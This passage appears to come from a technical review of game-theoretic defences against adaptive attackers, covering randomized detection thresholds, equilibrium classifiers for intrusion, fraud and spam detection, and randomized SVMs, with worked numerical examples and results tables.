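People also randomize thresholds for a reason that has nothing to do with attackers. A ROC curve can have a dent, where one threshold does worse than a mixture of two others. Scott, Niranjan and Prager (1998), in *Realisable Classifiers*, proved that by choosing at random between two classifiers, one can achieve any combination of error rates on the straight line between them. In this invented example, the middle threshold lies in a dent:

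| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate | Value of the strongest attack that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 60% | 12 |
| Middle | 20% | 65% | 5 |
| Low | 30% | 90% | 2 |

Choosing between the high and low thresholds by coin toss gives a false positive rate of 20% and a detection rate of 75%, which is better than the middle threshold on past attacks and any others like them. Provost and Fawcett therefore advise dropping classifiers that lie in a dent in the ROC curve, since they can never be the best choice.

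Lisý and colleagues pointed out that this is no longer true with an adaptive attacker. Suppose the defender loses whatever the attacker gains from a successful attack. Against the middle threshold, the attacker launches an attack worth 5. Against the coin toss, an attack worth 12 succeeds half of the time. With a penalty of 2 when the attack is detected, the attacker earns 5 on average, more than the 2 from the weak attack that always succeeds. Replacing the middle threshold with the coin toss therefore raises the defender's loss from 5 to an average of 6.

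If the penalty is 10, the strong attack earns only 1 on average, so the attacker chooses the weak one and the defender loses only 2. The coin toss can be better or worse than the threshold it replaces, depending on the attacker's payoffs, and the mended curve gives the wrong losses for the defender. Lisý and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this. They left the dents in the curves they used for their experiments.

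### Tests on an intrusion detection system

The ROC curves came from a real intrusion detection system. Lisý and colleagues set the cost of a false alarm at 15, to reflect how far legitimate events outnumber attacks, and assumed equal numbers of adaptive and non-adaptive attackers. The penalty was 2, and the reward rose linearly with the strength of the attack, up to about 10. The defender could choose from ten thresholds with evenly spaced false positive rates from 0 to 1, and an eleventh that was the best fixed threshold given that attackers respond to it.

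Lisý, Kessl and Pevný first looked at two detectors, one for password guessing and one for Skype supernodes, which are computers that relay other users' Skype traffic. In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender used a high threshold 54% of the time and lower ones often enough to make strong attacks unattractive. The attacker chose an attack that even the lowest of these thresholds let through, less than half as strong as the one they would have used against the best fixed threshold.

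If the defender uses no threshold above the high one, an attack just below the high threshold succeeds 54% of the time. If that attack is worth 8, it earns $0.54 \times 8 - 0.46 \times 2 = 3.4$ on average. The attacker therefore prefers a weaker attack that always succeeds if it is worth more than 3.4.

Lisý and colleagues then computed the equilibria for 34 other ROC curves. The table shows how much lower the defender's expected cost was at equilibrium than with the best fixed threshold.

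| | Smallest reduction | Average | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg equilibrium | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5% | 9% | 14% |

Colbaugh and Glass did not make this comparison, in which the fixed threshold already takes the attacker into account. For the first two detectors, choosing a fixed threshold with the attacker in mind helped the defender little, and randomizing the threshold helped much more.

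The gain is smaller in the Nash equilibrium because the defender cannot commit. The attacker then also randomizes, almost evenly over the thresholds the defender uses, so that the defender cannot exploit a predictable attack. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows, for a related game, that the two equilibria give the same payoffs if the game is zero-sum up to a weighting of the payoffs. Lisý and colleagues' game does not meet this condition because the attacker's penalty does not benefit the defender.

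The 15% also depends on attackers knowing and believing the odds. An attacker who wrongly expects the high threshold every time will launch a strong attack, which still succeeds 54% of the time. Defenders who randomize to deter attackers therefore have a reason to publish their odds.

### Two thresholds may be enough

In another test, on a detector for scans that probe many computers in turn, Lisý and colleagues allowed only two thresholds, the best fixed one and a second that they varied. Randomizing between the two was enough to lower the defender's loss substantially. For many choices of the second threshold, the defender's probabilities of using each threshold were the same in the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria, so the defender did not need to know which game they were playing.

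More recent work on a similar problem also suggests that two options provide most of the benefit. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, studied people who alter their data to get a favorable decision, for instance on a loan. For each decision, they picked one of two decision trees at random, with equal odds. On three data sets, this was up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. Adding more trees improved accuracy little and sometimes reduced it.

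The two trees helped only when altering one's data was moderately hard. If it was very hard, nobody did it, and if it was very easy, people could satisfy both trees at once. Geary and Gouk also tested a single tree that the defender kept secret. It did at least as well as the random draw at first, but on the credit card data it lost its advantage once people had pooled about 100 observed decisions, while the random draw stayed effective.

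### False alarms

In the Stackelberg equilibrium that Lisý and colleagues describe, the defender spends 13.5% of the time on a threshold with a false positive rate of just under 0.8, so this threshold alone accounts for false alarms on about 11% of all legitimate events. The defender spends about a third of the time on other thresholds that add more false alarms. If attackers didn't adapt, the defender could always use the high threshold and avoid these extra alarms.

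This false-alarm rate may be acceptable in intrusion detection, because an alert only leads an analyst to check the login, which a person who mistyped a password may never notice. The reported savings also include a cost of 15 for each false alarm. A mail filter with an 11% false-alarm rate would send one in nine legitimate messages to the spam folder, while the randomly drawn SpamAssassin weights in Biggio and colleagues' experiment blocked 0.69%. A mail provider would assign a much higher cost to each false alarm, and would then have to choose a less strict second threshold or give up randomizing.

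A false positive rate of 11% is high even for intrusion detection. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for these systems because attacks are so rare. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a rate of 11% produces about 1,100 false alarms for each attack. According to *Intrusion Detection*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore the system or turn it off. The mixture is therefore practical only if alerts take very little effort to check, for instance because a second program does most of the checking.

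How often the defender draws a threshold also matters. If the defender draws one every morning, about one day in seven brings alerts for nearly 80% of legitimate events. Drawing separately for each event spreads the alerts evenly across days. It also makes long attacks harder, because the attacker, unlike a spammer who resends a message, has to get past every draw. An attack that gets past each draw with probability 54% has less than a 5% chance of getting past five in a row.

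### Assumed payoffs

Lisý and colleagues assumed the payoffs in these experiments rather than measuring them. They also do not state the defender's loss from a missed attack. The size of the savings is therefore a poor guide to what a particular company could expect.

A wrong guess about the attacker can also undo the deterrent. In the earlier example with attacks worth 8 and 3, using the low threshold half of the time was just enough at a penalty of 2. If the penalty is really 1, the strong attack earns 3.5 on average and the attacker goes back to it. The defender can guard against this by using the low threshold somewhat more often, but this causes more false alarms. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan considered the need for such payoffs a limitation of game theory, since they are hard to estimate. The ordinary method needs only the probability of an attack, which is easier to obtain. *A Bayesian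 Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021), which deals with industrial control systems, assumes that the defender knows only the probabilities of the attacker's possible aims.

A defender can limit the number of false alarms instead of assigning them a penalty. *Optimal strategies for detecting data exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, 2017) does this for a company whose employees might smuggle out data through Google Drive. The detector raises an alarm if someone uploads more than a threshold amount in six hours. Durkota and colleagues used 12 weeks of real uploads by 5,864 people, sorted the people into seven groups with similar habits, and limited the false positive rate to 1% for both fixed and random thresholds. The table shows how much data a well-informed insider could expect to get out, with later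 uploads counting for less.

| Thresholds | Insider stops normal uploads | Insider continues normal uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Same false positive rate for each group | 65.3 MB | 12.3 MB |
| Best fixed threshold for each group | 33.6 MB | 5.0 MB |
| Best random thresholds for each group | 23.7 MB | 3.6 MB |

Randomizing reduced the loss by 29% in both cases without exceeding the limit on false alarms. Choosing better fixed thresholds helped more, cutting the loss by about half or more compared with the simple rule in the first row.

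Randomizing may also have helped partly because the list of thresholds was short. Each threshold was four times as large as the one below it, so a defender with fixed thresholds probably could not use the full 1% of false alarms allowed. A defender who mixes two neighboring thresholds can hit that limit exactly, which would help even against an attacker who never adapts. Testing more closely spaced fixed thresholds would show how much of the 29% is due to unpredictability.

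## Solving for the equilibrium over all possible classifiers: Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017

Lisý and colleagues took a trained detector as given and let the defender choose only its threshold. Three years later, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio let the defender choose any classifier. They proved that the defender still needs only thresholds, but should score an input by how much an attacker would gain from it instead of by how suspicious it looks, which is the usual score.

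### A game that is almost zero-sum

Someone is using the defender's system, and with probability $p$ that person is an attacker. Normal users choose their inputs according to a known distribution $P_N$. An attacker chooses an input $x$, for instance how many times to access a server, and gets a reward $R(x)$. If the defender flags the input, the attacker keeps the reward but loses $c_d$, which could be the profit from future attacks. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the defender flags $x$, the attacker's expected payoff is

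$$R(x) - c_d\,q(x)$$

and the defender's is

$$-\bigl[R(x) - c_d\,q(x)\bigr] - \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}\sum_{x'} P_N(x')\,q(x')$$

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus $c_{fa}$ for each false alarm. The defender's payoff is per attacker, so it includes the false alarms from $(1-p)/p$ normal users.

Only the false alarms keep the game from being zero-sum, and the attacker can't affect them. Suppose we added the defender's loss from false alarms to the attacker's payoff. The game would then be zero-sum, but the attacker's best responses would stay the same, because the attacker's choice of input doesn't change the added amount. The two games therefore have the same equilibria, so the defender's equilibrium strategy also gives the best guaranteed payoff, whether or not the attacker knows the probabilities the defender uses to choose a classifier.

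There is usually no equilibrium in pure strategies, because the attacker wants to stay just below the threshold and the defender wants to lower it to match. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio gave this explanation in *Computing the Nash Equilibria of Intruder Classification Games* for an earlier version of the game that simply assumed thresholds.

### Why thresholds on the reward are enough

Both payoffs depend on the defender's classifiers only through $q(x)$. As in Li and Vorobeychik's linear program, the defender can produce any set of these probabilities by mixing classifiers, so the problem is to find the equilibrium $q(x)$ for each input.

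Take two inputs, $x$ and $y$, that normal users sometimes send and that the defender sometimes flags. In equilibrium, attackers must use both. If no attacker sent one of them, flagging it would cause nothing but false alarms, and the defender would stop. An attacker who uses both must also earn the same from each, which means that

$$R(y) - R(x) = c_d\,\bigl[q(y) - q(x)\bigr]$$

The input with the higher reward therefore has the higher probability of being flagged, and the gap between the two probabilities is the difference in reward divided by the detection cost. An input that the defender never flags must have a lower reward than either of these two inputs, or the attacker would switch to it.

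So the probability of flagging an input rises in steps with its reward, and the defender can produce any such pattern by randomizing over thresholds. Suppose the defender should flag inputs worth 2 with probability 1/4 and inputs worth 3 with probability 1/2. It can choose to flag every input worth 2 or more with probability 1/4, only inputs worth 3 with probability 1/4, and nothing with probability 1/2. The probability of choosing each threshold equals the increase in the flagging probability at that reward.

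Flagging an input that normal users never send causes no false alarms, so in some equilibria the probability of flagging such an input doesn't fit the staircase. Dritsoula and colleagues showed that one can always change these probabilities to fit without affecting either player's payoff.

This makes the defender's problem smaller. With ten yes-or-no features, for example, the defender has at most 1,025 thresholds to consider, one for each possible input and one that flags nothing. The attacker's problem shrinks as well, because inputs with the same reward are interchangeable. If an attacker has ten time steps and can attack one of two targets or do nothing at each step, there are 59,049 possible sequences. If the reward depends only on the number of attacks on each target, there are at most 66 different rewards.

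The result also implies that the usual way of designing a classifier can be wrong for this problem. Logistic regression, for example, always produces a flat boundary. If the attacker's reward doesn't combine the features linearly, no choice of weights gives the best boundary.

### The equilibrium odds

Number the possible rewards from lowest to highest, $r_1, r_2, \dots$, and let $\beta_i$ be the probability that the defender uses $r_i$ as the threshold and $\alpha_i$ the probability that the attacker goes for $r_i$. Then

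$$\beta_i = \frac{r_i - r_{i-1}}{c_d}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(r_i)$$

The defender chooses probabilities that make the attacker indifferent between attacks with different rewards. The attacker, in turn, makes the defender indifferent about flagging by choosing each attack in proportion to how often normal users behave the same way. The formulas for these probabilities hold from some starting reward up to the highest one, except at the two ends of that range, which receive the remaining probability.

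Suppose that the possible rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and that 70%, 20% and 10% of normal users have inputs with these rewards. One user in five is an attacker, the detection cost is 4, and a false alarm costs 1.5. There are four normal users for every attacker, so flagging every normal user would cost the defender 6 per attacker.

The starting point depends on how far the defender should lower the attacker's best payoff. For each reduction of 1, the defender must flag every input worth more than the new limit an additional 1/4 of the time.

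| Attacker's best payoff | Probability of flagging inputs worth 1, 2 and 3 | Cost of false alarms | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1/4 | 0.15 | −2.15 |
| 1 | 0, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.60 | −1.60 |
| 0 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 2.10 | −2.10 |

The defender should stop reducing the attacker's payoff once it reaches 1. Reducing it further would mean flagging inputs worth 1, which most normal users send, and the extra false alarms would hurt the defender more than the reduction would help. In equilibrium, the defender flags inputs worth 2 or more with probability 1/4, only those worth 3 with probability 1/4, and nothing with probability 1/2. The attacker chooses inputs worth 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15.

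At these odds, attackers make up 27% of the users with inputs worth 2 and 27% of those with inputs worth 3. At exactly this share, flagging a user is as good for the defender as letting them pass. A model trained on such data would assign a 2 and a 3 the same probability of coming from an attacker, although the defender has to flag one twice as often as the other.

If the defender has to use a fixed threshold and the attacker knows it, flagging only inputs worth 3 is best. The attacker then takes 2 without risk, and the defender's payoff is −2.6. Flagging inputs worth 2 or more gives −2.8, flagging nothing gives −3, and flagging everyone gives −5. Randomizing improves the defender's payoff by 1 over the best fixed threshold without increasing false alarms, since both flag 10% of normal users.

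The mixture does much worse than the fixed threshold if attackers don't adapt. If they always choose inputs worth 3, the fixed threshold catches them all and gives the defender a payoff of 0.4, while the mixture catches half and still gives −1.6. If some attackers adapt and the others always choose inputs worth 3, the fixed threshold is best when fewer than 30% adapt, and the equilibrium mixture is best only when more than 85% do. In between, the defender does best by flagging every input worth 3 and a quarter of those worth 2.

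### The numerical study

In Dritsoula and colleagues' main example, an attacker can hit a target up to 100 times for a reward of 1 per hit. Normal users have 100 opportunities and take each with probability 0.2, so they average 20 hits. One user in five is an attacker, the detection cost is 120, and the false-alarm cost is 140.

In equilibrium, the attacker hits the target at least 23 times and imitates the upper tail of normal behavior. The defender uses each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120 and flags nobody the remaining 36% of the time. The defender's expected loss is about 25.5 per attacker, compared with about 32.7 for the best fixed threshold, 32 hits. The mixture flags about 0.45% of normal users, compared with 0.31% for the fixed threshold.

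At equilibrium, an attacker who hits the target all 100 times escapes detection 36% of the time, although the chance that a normal user would do this is about one in $10^{70}$. Dritsoula and colleagues called it somewhat counterintuitive that the defender uses such lenient thresholds. The defender gains essentially nothing from this leniency. Always flagging users with 40 hits or more would catch every careless attacker in that range. It would also add false alarms for about four normal users in a million, which would reduce the defender's payoff by roughly 0.002 per attacker. A real defender should do this, since the equilibrium odds are only very slightly better against a perfect opponent and much worse against a clumsy one. Dritsoula and colleagues similarly suggest looking first for attackers who follow a fixed pattern and then using the equilibrium odds on the rest.

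They also varied the parameters. As each hit became more valuable relative to the detection cost, attackers hit the target more often, until they always attacked at full strength even though the defender always caught them. A higher false-alarm cost made the defender use higher thresholds, which helped the attacker, but the attacker's payoff rose in jumps with long flat stretches between them. In the three-reward example, the defender's odds are likewise the same for any false-alarm cost between 1 and 3.33, so a rough estimate of that cost is good enough.

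In the last experiment, the defender gains a second feature. The attacker accesses a valuable server zero, one or two times, and scans the rest of the network either aggressively or discreetly. Aggressive scanning finds more but produces many failed connections, which are rare among normal users. At first the defender looks only at accesses to the server. When the defender starts using failed connections too, its payoff rises sharply for as long as the attacker doesn't know. Once both sides know, most of the improvement disappears.

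We can work out from the paper's parameters why some of it remained. The attacker earns 5.1 in equilibrium with or without the second feature, so the feature doesn't reduce the damage from a well-informed attacker. It does reduce false alarms, because the defender can flag only the users who access the server twice and also have many failed connections (1.8% of normal users), instead of everyone who accesses it twice (9%).

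### Blocked spam does not fit

The attacker in this game gets the reward $R(x)$ even when the defender flags the input. In the most familiar application, a spam filter that hides flagged messages from the recipient, the spammer gets nothing from a flagged message. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot capture this case. So a mail provider cannot directly use the result to randomize a filter, although the paper's introduction uses spam as an example.

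The assumption is more reasonable when detection comes late. A publisher of fake news has already earned advertising money by the time a platform identifies the story as false, and then loses the chance to earn more. The owner of a malicious app has also made some money before the app store removes it. In both cases, the loss is roughly the same regardless of the size of the first attack, which the proof also requires. Tax fraud is a counterexample, because the fine usually depends on the amount the taxpayer concealed.

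The defender must also gain exactly what a detected attacker loses. This may be roughly true when an app store bans a malicious app, because the store can show advertisements in a legitimate app instead. But an attacker who is arrested could lose far more than the defender gains.

### More general payoffs and several kinds of attacker

Loiseau and Roussillon called the earlier payoffs "unreasonable in many applications such as bank fraud" and replaced them in 2021. In their game, an attacker gains $U(x)$ if the input $x$ passes and loses $L(x)$ if the defender flags it, where $U$ and $L$ can be any functions. The defender's loss from a false alarm can also differ from one input to another. They kept the assumption that the defender loses what the attacker gains, so the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one.

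They also let the defender be uncertain about what the attacker wants. There are several types of attacker, each with its own $U_i$ and $L_i$, and the defender knows only how common each type is. The defender sets a limit $G_i$ on what each type can earn on average. An attacker of type $i$ earns $(1-q)U_i - qL_i$ from an input, so to enforce all the limits with as few false alarms as possible, the defender flags $x$ with probability

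$$q_G(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \max_i \frac{U_i(x) - G_i}{U_i(x) + L_i(x)}\right\}$$

If several types would like to use the same input, the type that requires the highest probability determines it. The only remaining question is how high to set the limits. Loiseau and Roussillon proved that the best ones maximize

$$-p\sum_i p_i G_i - (1-p)\sum_x C_{fa}(x)\,P_N(x)\,q_G(x)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attackers of type $i$ and $C_{fa}(x)$ is the cost of a false alarm. This is the calculation in the table above, with one limit for each type of attacker. If there are three types, the defender has to find three numbers, no matter how many features the inputs have.

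The model can represent a filter that blocks spam. Suppose the three-reward example stays the same except that a flagged attacker gets nothing, so $U(x)$ is the reward and $L(x)$ is zero.

| | Flagged attacker keeps the reward and loses 4 | Flagged attacker gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of flagging inputs worth 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 2/3 |
| Share of normal users flagged | 10% | 16.7% |
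| Defender's payoff | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Payoff with the best fixed threshold | −2.6 | −2.6 |

Randomizing still helps, but not as much, and it now requires more false alarms than the best fixed threshold. A detected spammer loses only the value of the message, so the defender has to flag inputs more often to deter spammers as much. Using the wrong payoffs does little harm in this case, because the odds from the 2017 model would give −2.1 against this spammer, which is nearly as good as the optimum.

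Thresholds on the reward are no longer always enough. Loiseau and Roussillon tested a game in which the penalty for a detected attack rises steadily but drops back to zero at every tenth input. The defender's best probability of flagging an input changed with the penalty, because an attacker who faces a high penalty needs less deterring. The defender can still use thresholds, but has to draw them uniformly between 0 and 1 and apply them to $q_G(x)$ instead of the reward.

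In the same experiments, they added a second type of attacker that preferred low values where the first type preferred high ones. When the two types were equally common, the first type could get a higher payoff than when it was alone, because the defender had less reason to guard against it. When only 5% of attackers were of the second type, that type did very well. The inputs it preferred were also common among normal users, so blocking them would have caused too many false alarms to be worthwhile against such a rare attacker.

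### Learning the limits from data

The formula requires the defender to know how normal users behave and how common each type of attacker is. Loiseau and Roussillon showed that a sample of labeled data is enough. The defender replaces the two sums with averages over the sample and finds the best limits with a linear program, whose size depends on the sample size and not on the number of possible inputs. As the sample grows, the probability that these limits are exactly right approaches one exponentially fast, though the theorem doesn't give the rate.

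Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio tried this on 284,807 credit card transactions that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They used only the amount of each transaction, which averaged €88. A fraudster gains the amount if the payment goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. Blocking a valid payment costs the bank a fraction $\ell$ of the amount.

With these payoffs, the bank blocks a payment of amount $A$ above the limit $G$ with probability $1 - G/A$, and never blocks smaller ones. At $\ell = 0.006$, $G$ is around €70, so the bank blocks payments of €700 about 90% of the time. At $\ell = 0.074$, $G$ is around €630, and it blocks only about 10% of them. As in the three-reward example, the bank lowers the limit until the extra false alarms outweigh the savings. This happens when the share of valid payments above the limit reaches about $0.00172/\ell$,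 which is 29% at $\ell = 0.006$ and 2.3% at $\ell = 0.074$.

No bank could refuse nine out of ten valid payments of €700. The strict policy is optimal only because each refusal costs the bank €4.20 in the model. Loiseau and Roussillon say they chose the payoffs to illustrate the equilibrium, not for practical use.

The method also makes very little use of past attacks. Training uses each fraudulent transaction only to count attackers of each type, ignoring its amount and other features. This makes sense if every fraudster will adapt, but it discards everything a bank knows about the habits of those who won't. Loiseau and Roussillon suggest including such attackers by reducing the false-alarm cost for the inputs they use. This works as long as the cost doesn't become negative, so it fails for any input that the bank should obviously block.

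Loiseau and Roussillon used artificial data for tests where they could compute the true optimum. In a simplified version of the bank fraud game with 25,692 possible amounts, samples of 5,000 transactions gave nearly optimal results on average, although in most settings the limits were exactly right only about a fifth of the time. With samples as large as the credit card data, the limits were always exactly right. In a game with four types of attacker and 19 yes-or-no features (524,288 possible inputs), samples of only 100 were enough for near-perfect results. The payoffs in that game were random, so the method had no pattern to exploit.

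A defender without past data can learn the limits from experience. Each time an attacker of some type appears, the defender lowers the limit for that type a little. Each time a normal user sends an input that the defender might have flagged, the defender raises the limit responsible. These adjustments get smaller over time. In simulations with 19 features, the limits came close to the best ones within 10,000 rounds, and learning took longer with more types of attacker but not with more features. The defender has to find out after each round whether the user was an attacker and of which type, which is hard when some attacks go unnoticed.

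### When the defender can watch for longer

In all these games the defender judges each input separately. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) studies a defender who sees $n$ observations of the same user before deciding. The attacker chooses the probability distribution that generates the observations rather than the individual observations, and some distributions cost the attacker more than others. This model suits problems such as detecting image tampering, where the defender has many measurements of a single object.

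In equilibrium, the defender can use a likelihood ratio test, which flags the user if the observations are sufficiently more probable under the attacker's strategy than under normal behavior. Yasodharan and Loiseau proved that the defender's errors then fall exponentially as $n$ grows, at the same rate as if the attacker always used the distribution that minimizes its cost function. With enough observations, the defender can distinguish any distribution available to the attacker from normal behavior, so choosing one that is harder to detect isn't worth the added cost.

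In one of their simulations, each observation was a 0 or a 1. Normal users produced 1s half of the time, and the attacker gave up the least by producing them 80% of the time. The error rate eventually halved with about every 13 additional observations.

The theorem requires normal behavior to be far enough from everything the attacker can do. In another simulation, the attacker could choose any share of 1s from 60% to 90%, with the smallest penalty at 90%. If the attacker had stayed at 90%, the error would have halved about every 6 observations. Halving it actually took about 22, because the attacker accepted a larger penalty to choose a share closer to normal.

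When the condition does hold, the attacker's strategy converges to a single distribution as $n$ grows, and in further simulations Yasodharan and Loiseau found pure-strategy equilibria for large $n$. A defender who can watch each user for long enough may therefore not need to randomize, unlike one who has to judge a single message.

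## Drawing feature weights from a bell curve: two proposals and a puzzle

A linear filter is a list of weights, so a defender can draw the weights at random instead of choosing from a list of filters or thresholds. Two groups proposed doing this with the normal distribution, or bell curve. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014), in *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*, wanted to make a classifier harder to copy. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, used a game to work out how much each weight should vary. The second group's filter resisted evasion well, but their formulas imply that the defender should vary the weights as little as the game allows.

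### Weights that differ without changing most verdicts

An attacker who reverse-engineers a classifier can use the copy to find inputs that evade the original. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, a survey of attacks and defenses by Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), describes how Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang tried to prevent this. The defender draws the weights of a support vector machine from a multivariate normal distribution. Its covariance matrix, which sets how much each weight varies and which weights vary together, is chosen so that the drawn classifiers are accurate but differ from each other.

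The two aims conflict less than one might expect. Suppose the weights $w$ have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the filter flags a message $x$ if the score $w^\top x$ is positive. The score then also follows a bell curve, with mean $\mu^\top x$ and variance $x^\top \Sigma x$. If $y$ is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, a randomly drawn filter classifies $x$ correctly with probability

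$$\Phi\left(\frac{y\,\mu^\top x}{\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma x}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. For this to be at least 95%, the average score has to be on the correct side of the boundary by at least 1.645 standard deviations. Each training message therefore limits how much its own score may vary. But the weights can still vary a great deal if the changes cancel out in the scores of ordinary messages.

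For example, suppose a filter has two rules worth 4 points each on average and a threshold of 5. Each weight has a standard deviation of 1, but the two always add up to 8. Spam that matches both rules always scores 8 and a message that matches neither always scores 0, so the random draw doesn't affect them. If a spammer rewrites a message to match only one rule, the filter still catches it 16% of the time. With fixed weights of 4, the rewritten message would always get through.

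If ordinary mail never matches exactly one rule, however, the defender could give both rules a fixed weight of 6 and catch every message that does. The gap between spam and legitimate mail lets the defender use either the random filter or this stricter fixed one without blocking more legitimate mail. Randomness is more useful when some legitimate messages match exactly one rule, because the random filter blocks only 16% of them and the strict one blocks them all. This fits a result from *Randomizing SVM Against Adversarial Attacks Under Uncertainty*, in which Chen, Wang and Zhang (2018) learned a distribution of SVMs. Their randomized SVMs resisted attacks better while remaining accurate, especially when no boundary separates the two classes perfectly.

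Drawing new weights for every message makes the filter harder to copy, but not impossible. A message that the filter flags more than half of the time is on the spam side of the average filter's boundary, so an attacker can learn $\mu$ by repeating each probe often enough. If the filter flags a message 60% of the time, the attacker needs about 65 probes for the majority verdict to be right with 95% confidence. With a fixed filter, one probe is enough. Even an attacker who knows $\mu$ has to move a message some distance past the average boundary, because a message on the boundary gets through only half of the time. To get through 90% of the time, the message has to be 1.28 standard deviations past it.

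All these probes could also reveal the attacker. Miller and colleagues argue that an anomaly detector, which looks for unusual inputs, can catch reverse engineering based on queries. This defense doesn't require the classifier to be random.

### A game with an equilibrium in fixed filters

Rota Bulò and colleagues built on a game in which neither side randomizes. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, introduced it, and Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, developed it further. The defender chooses the weights $w$ of a linear filter while the attacker chooses a modified version $x_i'$ of each message $x_i$. Neither sees the other's choice first. In one version, the defender minimizes

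$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(w^\top x_i',\,y_i) + \frac{\rho_D}{2}\|w\|^2$$

and the attacker minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(w^\top x_i',\,-1) + \frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_i\|x_i'-x_i\|^2$$

Here $\ell(z,y)=\log(1+e^{-yz})$ is the logistic loss, which is small when the score $z$ has the same sign as $y$ and is large in magnitude. The defender wants the scores to match the true labels, and the attacker wants every score to be low. The $\rho_D$ term discourages large weights, and the $\rho_A$ term is the evasion cost. The attacker in this model represents all senders, including honest ones, but legitimate messages hardly change at equilibrium.

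The game is not zero-sum. Brückner and colleagues point out that a fraudster wants profit, while an e-mail provider wants to recognize spam without blocking legitimate mail, and these goals are not exact opposites. A filter designed for an attacker who only wants to do damage can therefore be too cautious. They also consider it pessimistic to assume that the attacker sees the filter first, because providers don't publish full details of their security measures.

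They proved that the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies if both losses are convex and smooth, both penalty terms are strongly convex, and the players choose from bounded convex sets. A function is convex if its graph never lies above a straight line between two of its points. Strongly convex functions also curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The equilibrium is unique if, in addition, the two losses have the same curvature and the penalties are large enough. In the version above, they are large enough if $\rho_D\rho_A \ge 1$. To meet this condition, the defender has to restrict the weights more when the attacker's penalty for modifying messages is smaller.

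Uniqueness matters because two players who aim for different equilibria can both end up with arbitrarily bad results. The 2009 paper had a uniqueness theorem, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof, so the 2012 paper derived new conditions. In tests, the learning algorithms kept finding the same solution even when $\rho_D\rho_A$ was a quarter of the required value. With much smaller values, some runs failed to converge or found different equilibria.

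A small example shows the outcome of the game. Suppose messages have a single feature, which is −1 for legitimate mail and 1 for unmodified spam, and $\rho_D=\rho_A=1$. Only the spammer modifies messages. The filter has one weight and flags messages with positive scores.

| | Filter's weight | Spammer's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unmodified mail | 0.401 | 0.769 |
| Retrained once | 0.369 | 0.789 |
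| Retrained twice | 0.372 | 0.787 |

After two rounds of retraining, the numbers barely change. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, filter and spammer kept going in circles.

But the filter still flags a message at 0.787, so the spammer gains nothing from the change. A real spammer would either push the score past the boundary at 0 or leave the message alone. In this game, the attacker gains a little from every reduction in the score, so both sides respond to each other in small steps. If only the verdict counted, the spammer's best response would jump between leaving the message alone and crossing the boundary. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that a loss that counts only wrong verdicts violates their conditions, and use smooth losses as approximations. Their proof also requires features that can vary continuously, which excludes features that record only whether a word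 appears in a message.

Allowing mixed strategies would not change the equilibrium of this game. For any attacker strategy, including a random one, the defender's expected cost is strongly convex in the weights, so exactly one set of weights is best. The same is true of the attacker's modifications. A player mixes at equilibrium only between choices that are tied for best, so neither player would mix here. If the defender is considering several filters, averaging their weights always gives a lower expected cost than drawing one of them at random.

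The equilibrium filter did somewhat better than an ordinary one in tests. Brückner and colleagues trained both kinds of SVM on 400 messages from each of four mail collections and tested them with and without the equilibrium attack. The table gives the F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged messages that are spam. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Mail collection | Ordinary SVM, no attack | Equilibrium SVM, no attack | Ordinary SVM, attack | Equilibrium SVM, attack |
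|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail provider | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.968 |

So a fixed filter can also lose accuracy on ordinary mail in exchange for protection against attacks. On the provider's mail, its accuracy fell 1.6 points without an attack and rose 1.1 points with one.

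The researchers also trained filters on old mail and tested them on later messages in chronological order, with no simulated attack. The equilibrium SVM was significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 of 80 comparisons and significantly worse in two. It helped least on the TREC 2007 collection, which covers only a few months, probably because spam had little time to change. The advantage shrank as the training sets grew. Training the equilibrium SVM took up to 150 times as long.

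### Bell curves for both players

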